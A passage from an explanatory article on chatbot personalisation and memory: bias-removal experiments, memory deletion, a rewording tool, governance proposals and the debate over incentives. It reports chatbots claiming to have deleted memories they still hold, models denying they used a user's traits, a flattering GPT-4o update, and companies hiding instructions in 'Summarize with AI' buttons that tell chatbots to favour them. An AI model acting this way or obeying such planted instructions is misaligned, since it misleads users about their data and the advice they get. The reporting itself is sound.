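The method is much less dependable when a user reveals two traits. The researchers tried to remove one trait's influence in 18 combinations of model and traits. Content associated with that trait fell significantly in seven of them, and the other trait's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven. In Mistral, removing the gender signal lowered gender-associated recommendations by 16.9 points and barely affected race-associated ones. In Qwen, trying to remove the race signal lowered race-associated recommendations by 13.0 points but also lowered age-associated ones by 10.4.

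The method may remove useful personalisation. If it suppresses the age signal, a child who asks for films might get the same suggestions as an adult. Someone could also make stereotyping worse by adding a signal instead of subtracting it. Yan and colleagues describe the method as a way to study causes, not as a tool ready for use in products. It also requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

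### What users can do

ChatGPT lets users read, edit and delete their saved memories. Daniel could remove the note about money, though like most users in the 2025 survey, he may not know that such notes exist. Deleting a note may not delete the conversation it came from, which the product can store separately.

Users can't always tell whether deleting a memory has worked. Miranda Bogen, who leads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes her team's tests of several systems in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. The systems sometimes claimed to have removed a memory, then revealed under further questioning that they still had the information. A reader who tried this with ChatGPT couldn't reproduce the result. A chatbot generates statements about its own memory as it does any other text, so neither result proves what was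 in storage. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that companies test whether deletion removes information or only stops the chatbot from mentioning it.

Reading saved memories could also reveal notes that someone else planted. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Microsoft researchers found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told chatbots to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first.

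A temporary chat can help with a single question, if it starts without the saved notes. Daniel could use one to get a second opinion on his mortgage that his old worry about money hasn't influenced, but he would have to supply any relevant details again. A temporary chat wouldn't stop the model from responding to cues in a user's message, so it would do little for Ruth. The benchmarks show what happens to answers without memory, but they don't test whether people know when to switch it off.

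Companies could also tell users when an answer draws on personal information, as Wang, Wu and colleagues propose. The product would have to track this itself, because models' denials that they used a trait are unreliable. Even an accurate list of the notes in the context wouldn't show whether they changed the answer. To find that out, the product would have to generate a second answer without the notes and compare the two.

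A notice that advice is tailored might also have the unwanted effect of making Daniel trust it more, since messages are more effective when people believe they are tailored. None of the studies described here tested such a notice on chatbot users.

Dash and colleagues designed and tested Attribution Shield, a tool that checks messages before the chatbot receives them. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if that information is sensitive and suggests less personal wording. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

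The researchers tried two versions on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged the new wording less revealing than the original 94% of the time for one version and every time for the other. Two of the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers and found that they stayed useful with the new wording in 87% and 91% of cases.

These results are promising, but a less revealing message can still reveal a sensitive topic, as a question about quitting cannabis does. The test also didn't check whether ChatGPT stopped saving notes about the user. Rewording works best when the answer doesn't depend on the person. Someone who leaves out their symptoms to protect their privacy may get worse medical advice.

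### Who should set the limits?

Kirk and colleagues proposed three levels of control over personalisation, in which no level can override the one above it. At the top, the law rules out some content for everyone, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, such as whether users can give a chatbot strongly partisan views. Users decide the rest, such as how simple or formal the answers should be and what the chatbot remembers.

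This scheme works well when a user asks for something harmful, but less well when nobody chose the result. Leaving a variable rate out of Daniel's answer breaks no law against extreme content and probably no company policy on political views. The scheme leaves such choices to the user, but Daniel never made this one. To cover such cases, companies would need rules about how an answer comes to be tailored, as well as what it may contain.

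The Future of Privacy Forum recommends asking for consent before personalising, limiting how long companies keep data, and setting stricter defaults for sensitive subjects, so that a chat about mental health gets more protection than one about restaurants. It also recommends testing whether a chatbot attributes traits such as religion or political views to users. Processing data on the user's device could reduce the risk of leaks, but may not be possible when the task requires a long context or many steps of reasoning. The Forum gives no measurements of how well these proposals work.

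Bogen argues that safety tests also need to cover a model together with the information it has accumulated about a person. Outside researchers would need realistic data to run such tests, and social media companies have often resisted giving them access. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying personalised advertising, saying the researchers had violated users' privacy.

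The EU's GDPR already applies to saved notes about identifiable people, so Daniel could see his note by requesting a copy of his data. Ruth couldn't see the product's guess about her age this way, because the product never saved it.

### Do companies and users want the same thing?

One argument for letting companies develop personalisation freely is that people like it. In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (a US think tank), Castro (2026) argues that policymakers should make personalisation more transparent and give users more control rather than hold back its development. A company that remembers a customer's allergies or half-finished project offers something useful, and people who don't want it can turn it off.

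Bogen accepts that many people will find memory helpful, but expects companies to collect far more than users would choose to give. Chatbots are fairly interchangeable, so a company can keep customers by knowing things about them that its competitors don't. Companies that need to pay for computing power may also use this knowledge to sell advertising or keep people talking. She argues that social media companies made similar promises about relevance and still rank posts largely by engagement.

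Stanford HAI's workshop report *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) calls for a personal memory that people can take from one service to another, which would weaken the incentive to lock users in. Daniel could then change chatbots without starting again, but the note about money would also transfer to each new service unless he could easily correct it.

The evidence gives each side some support. People want tailored answers to many everyday questions, and the comparison with social media is still a prediction. But a company can end up with a flattering product without bad intentions, as one of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o showed. OpenAI reversed the update within days, which suggests that public complaints can get an obvious fault fixed.

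Castro's approach is less likely to work for faults that users can't see. People can switch off a feature that annoys them, but an answer narrowed by personal information looks complete, so complaints and settings are unlikely to correct it. Finding the fault requires asking the same question with and without that information, and companies are currently in the best position to do that.
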